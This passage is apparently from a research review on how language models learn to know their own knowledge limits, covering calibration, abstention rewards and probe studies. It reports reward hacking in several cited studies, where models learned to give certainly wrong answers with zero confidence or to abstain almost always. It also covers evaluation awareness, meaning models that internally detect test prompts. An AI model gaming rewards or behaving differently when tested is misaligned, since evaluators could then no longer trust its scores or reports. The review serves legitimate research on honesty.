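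Fine-tuning had taught little that was specific to the model. Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own. Kadavath and colleagues had linked the ability to predict errors to self-knowledge, but Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it is mostly general. Their results differ less than their conclusions, since a model's advantage on its own labels was only about 0.01 in Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 experiments.

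### A test with invented facts

General difficulty should help less with facts that researchers have made up. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used such facts to test whether a trained self-report extends to new knowledge. They asked models a question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. Their measure compares how often the model says yes when its answer is right (the hit rate) with how often it says yes when its answer is wrong (the false alarm rate):

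$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model whose yes has no relation to its accuracy scores 0. One that says yes for 69% of its right answers and 31% of its wrong ones scores about 1.

Their training method makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, tests the copies on both questions and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that did best. A right answer with a yes earns 2 points, a wrong answer with a yes earns 0, and a no earns 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The reward for accuracy stops a model from scoring well by answering everything wrongly and claiming ignorance.

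Training on trivia raised $d'$ in five post-trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to a range of 0.89–1.02. Before this training, the probability of "yes" already separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in the three Qwen models. The 3-billion-parameter model, for example, had an AUC of 0.60. Training raised the AUC of all three to about 0.75.

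Park and colleagues first trained the smallest model on half the question-and-answer pairs from a dataset about fictional events, which raised its accuracy to 52%. They then trained it to report whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions, but not to the fictional ones. Its $d'$ on the fictional questions still rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning exposes self-knowledge, because the trivia labels contained no information about which fictional facts the model had learned. The model may only have recognised the wording, without checking whether it could recall an answer, but recognition would still be information about its own training. Some fictional questions may also have been easier than others for any model to learn.

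The models also got better at using "I don't know", which never appeared in this training. When the prompt offered it as an option, the 3-billion-parameter model made the right choice 78% of the time, up from 60%, answering questions it could answer and abstaining on those it couldn't.

Park and colleagues then applied only the largest 10% of the weight changes to the smallest model and obtained about 75% of the improvement in $d'$. They suggest that a small part of the network may specialise in self-assessment. A concentrated change would fit the idea that fine-tuning connects existing parts. The result is less striking if the weight changes followed a normal distribution, which is plausible for a method that adds up random noise, because the largest tenth would then account for about 44% of the total squared change.

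### Two signals in one confidence

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* is the most detailed study of what models learn when trained on their own accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned ten open models, including two base models, on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions each came in four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets.

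The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They trained an adapter and a linear probe to predict that probability from the question and its options, before the model answered. The original model, without the adapter, answered the questions. The researchers kept whole categories, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and multiplication by a one-digit number, out of training.

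The rise in correlation with accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73, which compares verbal reports with probe readings, comes from these held-out categories. What the trained confidence follows is more revealing. The researchers compared it with output consistency, which they measured as

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ and $M$ is the number of options. If all the options are equally likely, $C$ is 0. If one option has all the probability, $C$ is 1, whether or not that option is correct.

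For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on the held-out medical questions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high when the model firmly chose an option, whether right or wrong. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On the held-out arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

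The table below shows how this depended on the training questions, averaged over all models. A positive difference means confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All five datasets | −0.13 |

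The researchers attribute the pattern to how much the test questions differ from the training questions. Philosophy has little in common with the other academic subjects, whereas one-digit multiplication closely resembles the other arithmetic in the training set. To check this, they measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions, using an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

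The two signals also appeared at different times during fine-tuning. Confidence began to follow consistency early, on both training and held-out questions. On academic and medical questions, confidence later matched accuracy almost perfectly for the training questions, but not for the held-out categories. Further training therefore taught the models how they did on particular questions without giving them a general ability to detect their own errors.

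Consistency is easy to compute from a model's output probabilities, so a probe at the end of the network might have been picking up those probabilities. The researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. On academic and medical questions, confidence still followed consistency about as strongly as before (a difference of −0.13, compared with −0.12 for the original probe). On arithmetic, the advantage for accuracy almost disappeared, falling from 0.27 to 0.02. Information about consistency is therefore available well before the output layer, while tracking accuracy seems to require the later layers.

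In these results, fine-tuning exposes some self-knowledge and installs some. A model has to concentrate its probability on some option to answer, so consistency exists before fine-tuning, and the adapter learns to report it. Fine-tuning installs the record of accuracy on familiar questions, which comes from the labels. The researchers call reading one's own consistency a first-person form of self-monitoring and compare the accuracy record to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model. For arithmetic, such an observer would only need to notice which sizes of number the model handles badly.

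Consistency and accuracy are strongly correlated, because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. A difference of −0.13 shows which one fits the models' confidence better, but that confidence could still reflect a mixture of the two. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the models answered without reasoning first.

The ten models included both the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Fine-tuning improved confidence in every model on every dataset, so the improvement didn't require earlier assistant training. On the held-out medical questions, the average probability of the correct option was 45% in the Qwen2.5 base model and 58% in its post-trained version. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 54% and 57%. The larger gap in Qwen2.5 may not mean that post-training added medical knowledge, because a model also scores higher on this measure when it becomes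 surer of correct answers it already favoured. The main results are averages over all ten models, so they can't show whether the base models relied more on consistency than the post-trained versions did.

### Two equally confident answers

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to the right answer on one question and 0.01 to each of the three other options. On another question, it gives 0.97 to a wrong answer and 0.01 to each of the rest, including the right one. The entropy is the same for both:

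$$H = -0.97\ln 0.97 - 3\,(0.01\ln 0.01) \approx 0.168.$$

The consistency is therefore $1 - 0.168/\ln 4 \approx 0.88$ on both questions, but the accuracy is 0.97 on one and 0.01 on the other.

A confidence that depends only on consistency must be the same for both questions. Its best possible value is the average accuracy over all questions with a consistency of 0.88. If the favoured option is right on 80% of them, that average is $0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.78$, which is somewhat low for the right answer and far too high for the wrong one.

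The harm from this confusion depends on how often the model is confidently wrong. In a well-calibrated model, the favoured option would be right on 97% of such questions, and the best prediction would be 0.94. Post-training often inflates confidence, which makes confident mistakes more common. Consistency is therefore probably a better guide to accuracy in base models than in assistants.

The model's record on similar questions could help tell the two cases apart. If it has often been confidently wrong about eye diseases, it can lower its confidence on the next question about them. This kind of accuracy tracking stays close to the training data, and it can't help with an unfamiliar subject.

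An internal difference between recalling a fact and repeating a misconception would be more widely useful. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* questions whether one always exists. Training text contains false statements, and a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with the same internal signal for both. Some confident errors may then be impossible to detect from the model's internal state. The paper also leaves open whether any system of limited size could hold a complete description of what it does and doesn't know, since that description would have to cover itself and might not fit. But a model doesn't need a complete description to give a useful estimate for one medical question.

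Huang and colleagues' probe results count against the strongest version of this doubt. Among answers that Mistral-7B gave with at least 95% confidence, the probes separated right from wrong with an AUC of about 0.8, so confident errors in that model differed from confident right answers in some way that the probes could detect. The result does not show that the model has a separate signal for misconceptions, because confidence still varied a little within that range and the probes may have relied partly on the difficulty of the questions.

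The remaining option is to look outside the model. A reliable document would settle the matter. A second model would help if it made different mistakes, but not if both models had learned the same misconception from the same web pages.

### Building a signal from parts

Fine-tuning could also build a signal just by combining parts the model learned in pretraining. The best-studied candidate concerns harmful requests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. They then looked for features that activate the model's general "harmful request" features across many prompts.

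Many of these inputs were features for specific dangers, such as software backdoors, and were active mostly in the kind of text used for pretraining. The general features were active mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. When the researchers built their feature dictionaries from pretraining text alone, they found very few features for refusal. They suggest that pretraining teaches the model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects them.

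The same could happen with the limits of knowledge. A base model may have separate signals for an unfamiliar name, for close competition between candidate answers, and for the general idea of missing information. None of these is enough alone to show that an answer is likely to be wrong. Familiarity misled Haiku, for example, when it recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but didn't know a paper he had written. Fine-tuning could combine the three into a better signal.

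This kind of change is hard to detect with probes. If the new signal is a weighted sum of the old ones, a linear probe on the base model can compute the same sum, so the signal will seem to have existed before fine-tuning. Only a nonlinear combination would look new. Suppose that strong agreement among a model's answers means it is right in most subjects but wrong in a subject full of misconceptions, while weak agreement means the opposite. A linear probe can only add the signals for agreement and subject, so it would fail on the base model. If it worked after fine-tuning, the combination would seem to be new, even though the base model already had both signals.

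Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that post-training generally affects when existing features are active rather than creating new ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The share of variation that the autoencoders could not explain rose by about 5% when the text switched from web pages to conversations, and by only another 2–3% when the model switched from base to chat.

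Their case study was refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took the 64 base-model features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%. Using the 64 features that responded most in the base model had a much weaker effect, and the two sets shared only 5 features. Post-training had apparently tied refusal to features that previously responded to other things.

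This supports assembling, but the approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it accounted for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest might consist of existing features that the method missed or of something new. An autoencoder trained on a base model can describe a chat model only in terms of the base model's features, so it is poorly suited to finding new ones. Galichin and colleagues review other studies that found features specific to the chat model by training autoencoders on both models together or on the differences between them.

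### Abilities that appear after pretraining

Post-training seems to create at least one self-related ability. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether models react differently to their own writing. They gave each model answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by that model and some by others, and measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities as it read. Each of five large post-trained models was more certain about the next token when reading its own text than any other model's.

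In checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, this effect was essentially absent from the base model. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After DPO, it also appeared when the text was in the user's turn or had no chat template. Reinforcement learning strengthened it further.

Pretraining gives a model little reason to learn to recognize its own output, since the model is trained only on text from other sources and never on the consequences of what it writes. It does give the model a reason to learn the limits of its knowledge, because the pretraining loss depends directly on how much probability the model gives to answers it is unsure of. Evidence that post-training creates self-recognition is therefore weak evidence that it also has to create an awareness of ignorance.

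Even self-recognition may rely partly on mechanisms learned in pretraining. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B became more certain after reading tokens it had expected and less certain after surprising ones. The post-trained version reacted to surprise about as strongly, but in the chat format its uncertainty, measured as entropy, also fell after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected. Post-training makes a model more confident in its own text, so that text contains few surprises. The mechanism from pretraining could then raise the model's confidence further as unsurprising tokens accumulate, so entropy may fall without the model representing the text as its own.

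The post-trained Llama model could also say when someone else had written the opening of its answer, but it did not use the surprise signal to do so. It seemed to compare the text with the topic it had planned to write about, and it did this only when it was about to give its verdict. So even if post-training strengthens an internal signal, a verbal report on the same subject may rely on something else.

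A model's awareness that someone is testing it developed differently. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied two sizes of Olmo 3 and found that the base models already had a direction that separates test prompts from real users' prompts. Supervised fine-tuning made this direction more accurate and rotated it, leaving a cosine similarity with the base model's direction of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Later stages hardly moved it (cosine similarity of 0.998 or above).

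The signal seems to come from pretraining, and fine-tuning seems to strengthen and partly redirect it. Its link to verbal reports was again weak. Across the six post-trained models, at least 93.9% of responses to test prompts contained no remark suggesting that the model suspected a test. The internal signal was also a poor predictor of which responses would contain such a remark, with correlations below 0.19. However, pushing the activations towards the "test" side of the direction made these remarks more common in most of the models where the researchers tried it.

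### Base models that have already read assistants' text

Many recent base models don't show what pretraining alone can do, though all comparisons with a base model assume that they do. Qwen2's developers included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data. Galichin and colleagues found that their autoencoders transferred unusually well from Qwen2.5 base models to the chat versions, and they attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. Web text collected since late 2022 also contains many of ChatGPT's answers, including its apologies for not knowing things.

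Both base models in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* are Qwen models. They learned to predict their own accuracy without the final stages of assistant training, but this does not show that ordinary text would have been enough.

The objection is weaker against the self-recognition result. The released Olmo 3 base model went through midtraining, which includes instruction data, yet it did not react differently to its own writing. Training on assistant-style text was evidently not enough to produce that ability. The objection is stronger against the signal for test prompts, because midtraining data with questions and worked answers could have taught the base models what a test looks like.

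The contamination objection matters for only one of the two questions about origin, which is whether predicting ordinary human text is enough to produce a signal that predicts a model's errors. If a released base model already has that signal, later fine-tuning can expose it, whatever text it came from. Older models provide better evidence about the effect of human text alone. Kadavath and colleagues published their results in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, so their models cannot have learned from its answers. After fine-tuning on trivia, those models could rank questions by how likely they were to answer them correctly, even on tasks they had not trained on, though often only a little better than chance.

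## What this means for training models to be honest

A model is honest about its limits when what it writes about its own knowledge matches the best evidence it has about that knowledge. This differs from accuracy. A model that gets only 30% of medical questions right is still honest if it states low confidence on the rest. If a more accurate model gets 95% right and claims certainty every time, but its activations mark the other 5% as doubtful, its reports omit doubt that the user needed to know about.

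A model can be honest in this sense and still say something false. If it learned a misconception from its training text, and nothing in its activations marks the misconception as doubtful, stating it with high confidence is honest but still misleads the user. Greater accuracy makes such cases rarer but can't replace honesty. In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

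Training can help by improving the model's evidence about whether its answers are right, or by making the model more likely to act on the evidence it already has. If a trained model's reports separate right answers from wrong ones no better than a probe or its answer probabilities did before training, training has probably improved only the reporting.

Fine-tuning appears partly to bring out a signal the model already has about what it knows, and partly to teach it which questions it gets wrong. A small set of labelled questions should therefore produce quick gains that carry over to new subjects but don't correct confident misconceptions. Enlarging the set should produce slower gains, which can correct those misconceptions, but only on questions like the ones in the training set.

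### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models grade like the simplest training reward, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined use this grading. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

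Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, so the incentive affects models even when their training includes no benchmark questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

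As a remedy, they propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Wang, Zhou and colleagues put the same scoring rule in their prompts, but here the examiner first chooses a threshold $t$ and then sets the penalty at $t/(1-t)$, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). The expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 at 70%. At $t = 0$ there is no penalty, so guessing is always worthwhile.

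Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. A stated threshold also makes it possible to test what the 2025 paper calls behavioural calibration, which is whether a model answers exactly those questions on which its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. When the instructions made clear that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so it could have guessed correctly on some of the questions it had earlier declined to answer.

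Kalai and colleagues also tested whether ordinary grading discourages a simple way of reducing errors. They had each of four models from late 2025 answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The error rates below are calculated from the scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

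| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Without any training, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. The consistency of the models' outputs already contained the information, but the models did not use it when they answered only once. Most of the errors that survive the check are ones a model repeats consistently, so exposing a consistency signal cannot fix them. Even with fewer errors, all four models would have dropped on an accuracy leaderboard.

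Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 in the prompt also improved the models' penalised scores. GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues saw near-constant answering at penalties of up to 100. But the four models still abstained far too little at penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

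### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can put the same incentives into training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, answer, analyse its own uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $r = 1$ for a right answer and $r = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

$$R = r - (q - r)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

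$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence $q$ equal to $p$, the probability that its answer is right. That reward is $p^2$, so the model can increase it only by finding an answer more likely to be right. The reward therefore favours both honesty and accuracy.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs to reason from. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, which made many questions hard or impossible to answer from the text. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on correctness alone. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six datasets the models had not trained on.

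| Source of confidence | AUC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUC, new datasets | Calibration error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
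| Calibration reward, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward seems mainly to have improved how the model reports its confidence. The model trained only on correctness stated useless confidences, but its answer probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better (0.72) than the calibration-trained model's stated confidence did (0.69). On the new datasets, however, the calibration-trained model's stated confidence reached 0.68, while no measure taken from the correctness-trained model exceeded 0.60, even with a separate classifier that was a second fine-tuned model of the same size. Calibration training may have produced a better signal of correctness, or the correctness-trained model may have had a signal that these measures missed.

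Part of the improvement probably comes from writing out an analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the calibration-trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on the new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.46 to 0.39, so the reward mattered more than the prompt. The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, which was 62.1% on HotpotQA with the reward and 63.0% without it.

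An error of 0.21 is still large, and other results show that the model's reported confidences were not coherent. When it gave several incompatible answers to one question from a new dataset, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1.

The exact form of the reward matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with several variants of the reward in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A model rewarded only on the Brier term can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Qwen2.5-3B learned to do this, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

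Doubling the Brier term while keeping the reward for correctness leaves a subtler loophole. A model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. On hard questions, it would therefore score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. On the hardest part of a modified HotpotQA, accuracy was 9.6% with the doubled term, 20.3% with the original reward and 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone. Some of the trained models' responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A model that responds this way is well calibrated but withholds answers it could have given.

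Tan, Lin and colleagues also proved that these rewards and the threshold penalties belong to one family. Suppose an examiner treats a stated confidence $c$ as a decision to answer at every threshold below $c$ and to abstain at every threshold above it. If the examiner adds up the scores over all thresholds, giving threshold $t$ the weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2,$$

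and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2.$$

Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward, which in effect scores the model on the penalised exam at every threshold at once.

### Getting the confidence to move

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some of the model's attempts. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned responses per question from three Qwen3 models. In 95% to 99.9% of the responses, the model gave its final choice a probability above 0.99, whether or not the choice was right. The model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, and the final token only copies it. A reward for correctness then has no better-calibrated attempts to reinforce.

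Supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples did much better in the same study. In the smallest model, it cut the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.07 on commonsense questions and from 0.19 to 0.05 on a dataset the model had not trained on. The small amount of data and the good transfer fit the exposing account. But the supervised models answered without reasoning, which changes what the final probability measures, and calibration error can also fall when a model becomes less confident overall. A modified reinforcement reward that acted directly on the final token's probability lowered the error by up to 9 percentage points while maintaining accuracy.

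Rewards for stated confidence can run into the same difficulty. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a reward like that of Damani and colleagues. In the longest run it describes, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned. Supervised training then reached a calibration error of 0.031. This was a pure case of exposing, because the training targets were confidences derived from the model's own hidden states.

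Supervised training can improve a model's calibration without improving how well its confidence ranks answers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), supervised confidence training improved calibration but lowered the AUC, which measures ranking, from 0.657 to 0.612 on new domains. Starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model improved both measures, on average, for all five confidence rewards tested. Damani and colleagues saw a similar benefit in mathematics, where a warm-up on 500 written analyses of uncertainty raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.78, but the warm-up also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

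*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) takes the definition of honesty most literally. Its reward compares the model's stated uncertainty with the spread of the model's own answers, adjusted for calibration, rather than with whether a single answer was right. This makes the target less noisy, but it also rewards high confidence in a misconception that the model repeats every time. The training can therefore make a model honest without making those errors easier to detect.

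### Rewarding abstention

Many applications need a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know, rather than give a confidence score. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It used GRPO, which compares each attempt at a question with the average score for a group of attempts. If the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. If some attempts are right, the average rises and training favors abstaining less. The training signal therefore depends on what the model can currently answer, without a separate list of what it knows.

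When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt, its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The same training method without documents also transferred to new questions. On Natural Questions, wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% while right answers stayed at about 44%. The model was therefore selective about which questions it declined, since declining at random would have reduced right answers too.

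Much of the information needed for abstaining was in the model before training. When Wei and colleagues took a majority vote over several responses from the original model, using more responses led to more abstention, fewer errors and higher accuracy. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for correctness almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward seems mostly to restore and strengthen the use of information that those methods suppress.

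The trained model abstained on 84.5% of the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the model recognises the limits of its knowledge. But an outsider could also identify questions that no model can answer, so the model could abstain on them without knowing its own limits.

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. If the reward for abstaining is $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $2c - 1 > a$. The shares of right answers in this table are calculated from the published CRAG scores.

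| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When the reward for abstaining rose from 0 to 0.5, the model abstained on another 9.7% of questions. Its right answers fell by 6.1 percentage points and its wrong answers by 3.6, so it had probably been getting about 63% of those questions right. This is what the theory predicts for questions on which the model's confidence is between 50% and 75%. Wei and colleagues call the neutral reward of 0 the best balance, but they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, the same trade-off that reward trains for. A hospital might reasonably prefer the bottom row because it has fewer wrong answers.

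Abstention learned this way seems to transfer better than abstention learned from fixed examples. Wei and colleagues also trained a model to write "I don't know" for questions it had failed in all 256 samples. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, that model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, while the original model got 83.0% right. The model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%. *KARL* (2026), which adapts the reward to the model's knowledge boundary, also generalised better to trivia, biomedical and science questions than methods that rely on data prepared in advance. But in *CalibraRL* (2026), which combines an abstention reward with a penalty on miscalibrated confidence, transfer varied with the pair of datasets used for training and testing.

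### When a model stops answering

A penalty for errors can also teach a model to decline almost every question. *KARL* calls this an abstention trap and shows an example in which a model trained with a batch size of 64 quickly reached 100% abstention. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen to a model that knows many of the answers.

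Suppose a model gets 95% of half its training questions right and 20% of the other half. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and declining scores 0. Answering is worthwhile above 82% confidence, so the best policy is to answer the first half and decline the second. But a model that answers everything loses about 1.3 points per question on average, and the fastest way to stop the losses is to become less willing to answer any question, including the ones it knows.

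The model should then learn to resume answering those questions, but it hardly gets the chance. Let $\sigma(v)$ be its probability of answering a question, where $v$ is an internal score, and let $m$ be the points it can expect from answering. Training changes $v$ in proportion to

$$\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr].$$

The term with $\beta$ is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose score was $v_0$. Engineers rely on it to prevent extreme changes. But the factor in front multiplies both this penalty and the incentive to answer, so when the model answers one time in a thousand, both are scaled down by a factor of about 0.001.

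Che and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions from the easier group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on those questions had caused the drop. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

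Ordinary training may be less fragile, because the researchers chose a mix of questions that made answering everything a losing policy, and the model chose whether to abstain with its first token. The three-way reward in *TruthRL* avoided the problem with a penalty of only 1. Che and colleagues suggest that larger penalties also cause a second problem under GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts. Once answers become so rare that a group contains at most one, this division cancels the size of the penalty, and a rule meant to require 82% confidence behaves as if it required 50%.

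Their solution is to train the model to answer every question and report a confidence, rewarding both. The threshold is applied only when someone uses the model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions above the threshold from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. An application can also change its threshold without retraining. But the experiments read the confidence from the model's activations with a linear probe, so they don't show that a confidence written in words would work as well.

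### Reports that stop matching the model

If a model's confidence is trained separately from its decisions, the model may not act on it, because the reward affects the number it writes after an answer, not whether it then relies on that answer. Kumaran found that stated confidence follows a model's readiness to commit more than its correctness, so the number can look consistent with the model's behaviour and still be wrong. The problem is greater for AI agents, which take many steps before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier calibration rewards all concern a single output, not the eventual success of a long task.

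Reports can also become outdated, because a label marking a fact as unknown to the model is correct only until the model learns it. Wei and colleagues added to the three-way reward a further reward for abstaining on questions the model had failed before training began. The average score fell from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to labels that did not keep up with the model's changing knowledge. Damani and colleagues suggest that their method may transfer well because the model has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule about which questions are hard would stop working. This is the same idea as training an adapter on several checkpoints, but nobody has isolated its effect in reinforcement learning.

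A developer who calibrates a model and then trains it further, on new facts or for correctness alone, should expect to recheck its calibration.

### Starting during pretraining

Kalai and colleagues show that adding many examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough to make a model honest. Those examples reflect what the writers did not know, which has little to do with what the model has failed to learn. Suppose that texts mentioning an obscure person's birthday give the date 60% of the time and call it unknown otherwise. A model that matches this text will give a date for 60% of the people it has never read about, and nearly all those dates will be wrong.

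A more targeted approach trains a model to express uncertainty where it makes mistakes. In 2024, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues added an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary of pretrained models and trained them further on ordinary text. When a model predicted the next token incorrectly, the training target moved some probability to the new token. The models then expressed uncertainty in many places where they would previously have made errors, and lost only a little of their factual knowledge. The method supplies an error label for every token of text, far more than any set of graded questions, and each label reflects what the model can predict at that point in training. But many wrong predictions concern wording rather than facts, so the model has to learn which of its errors come from a lack of knowledge.
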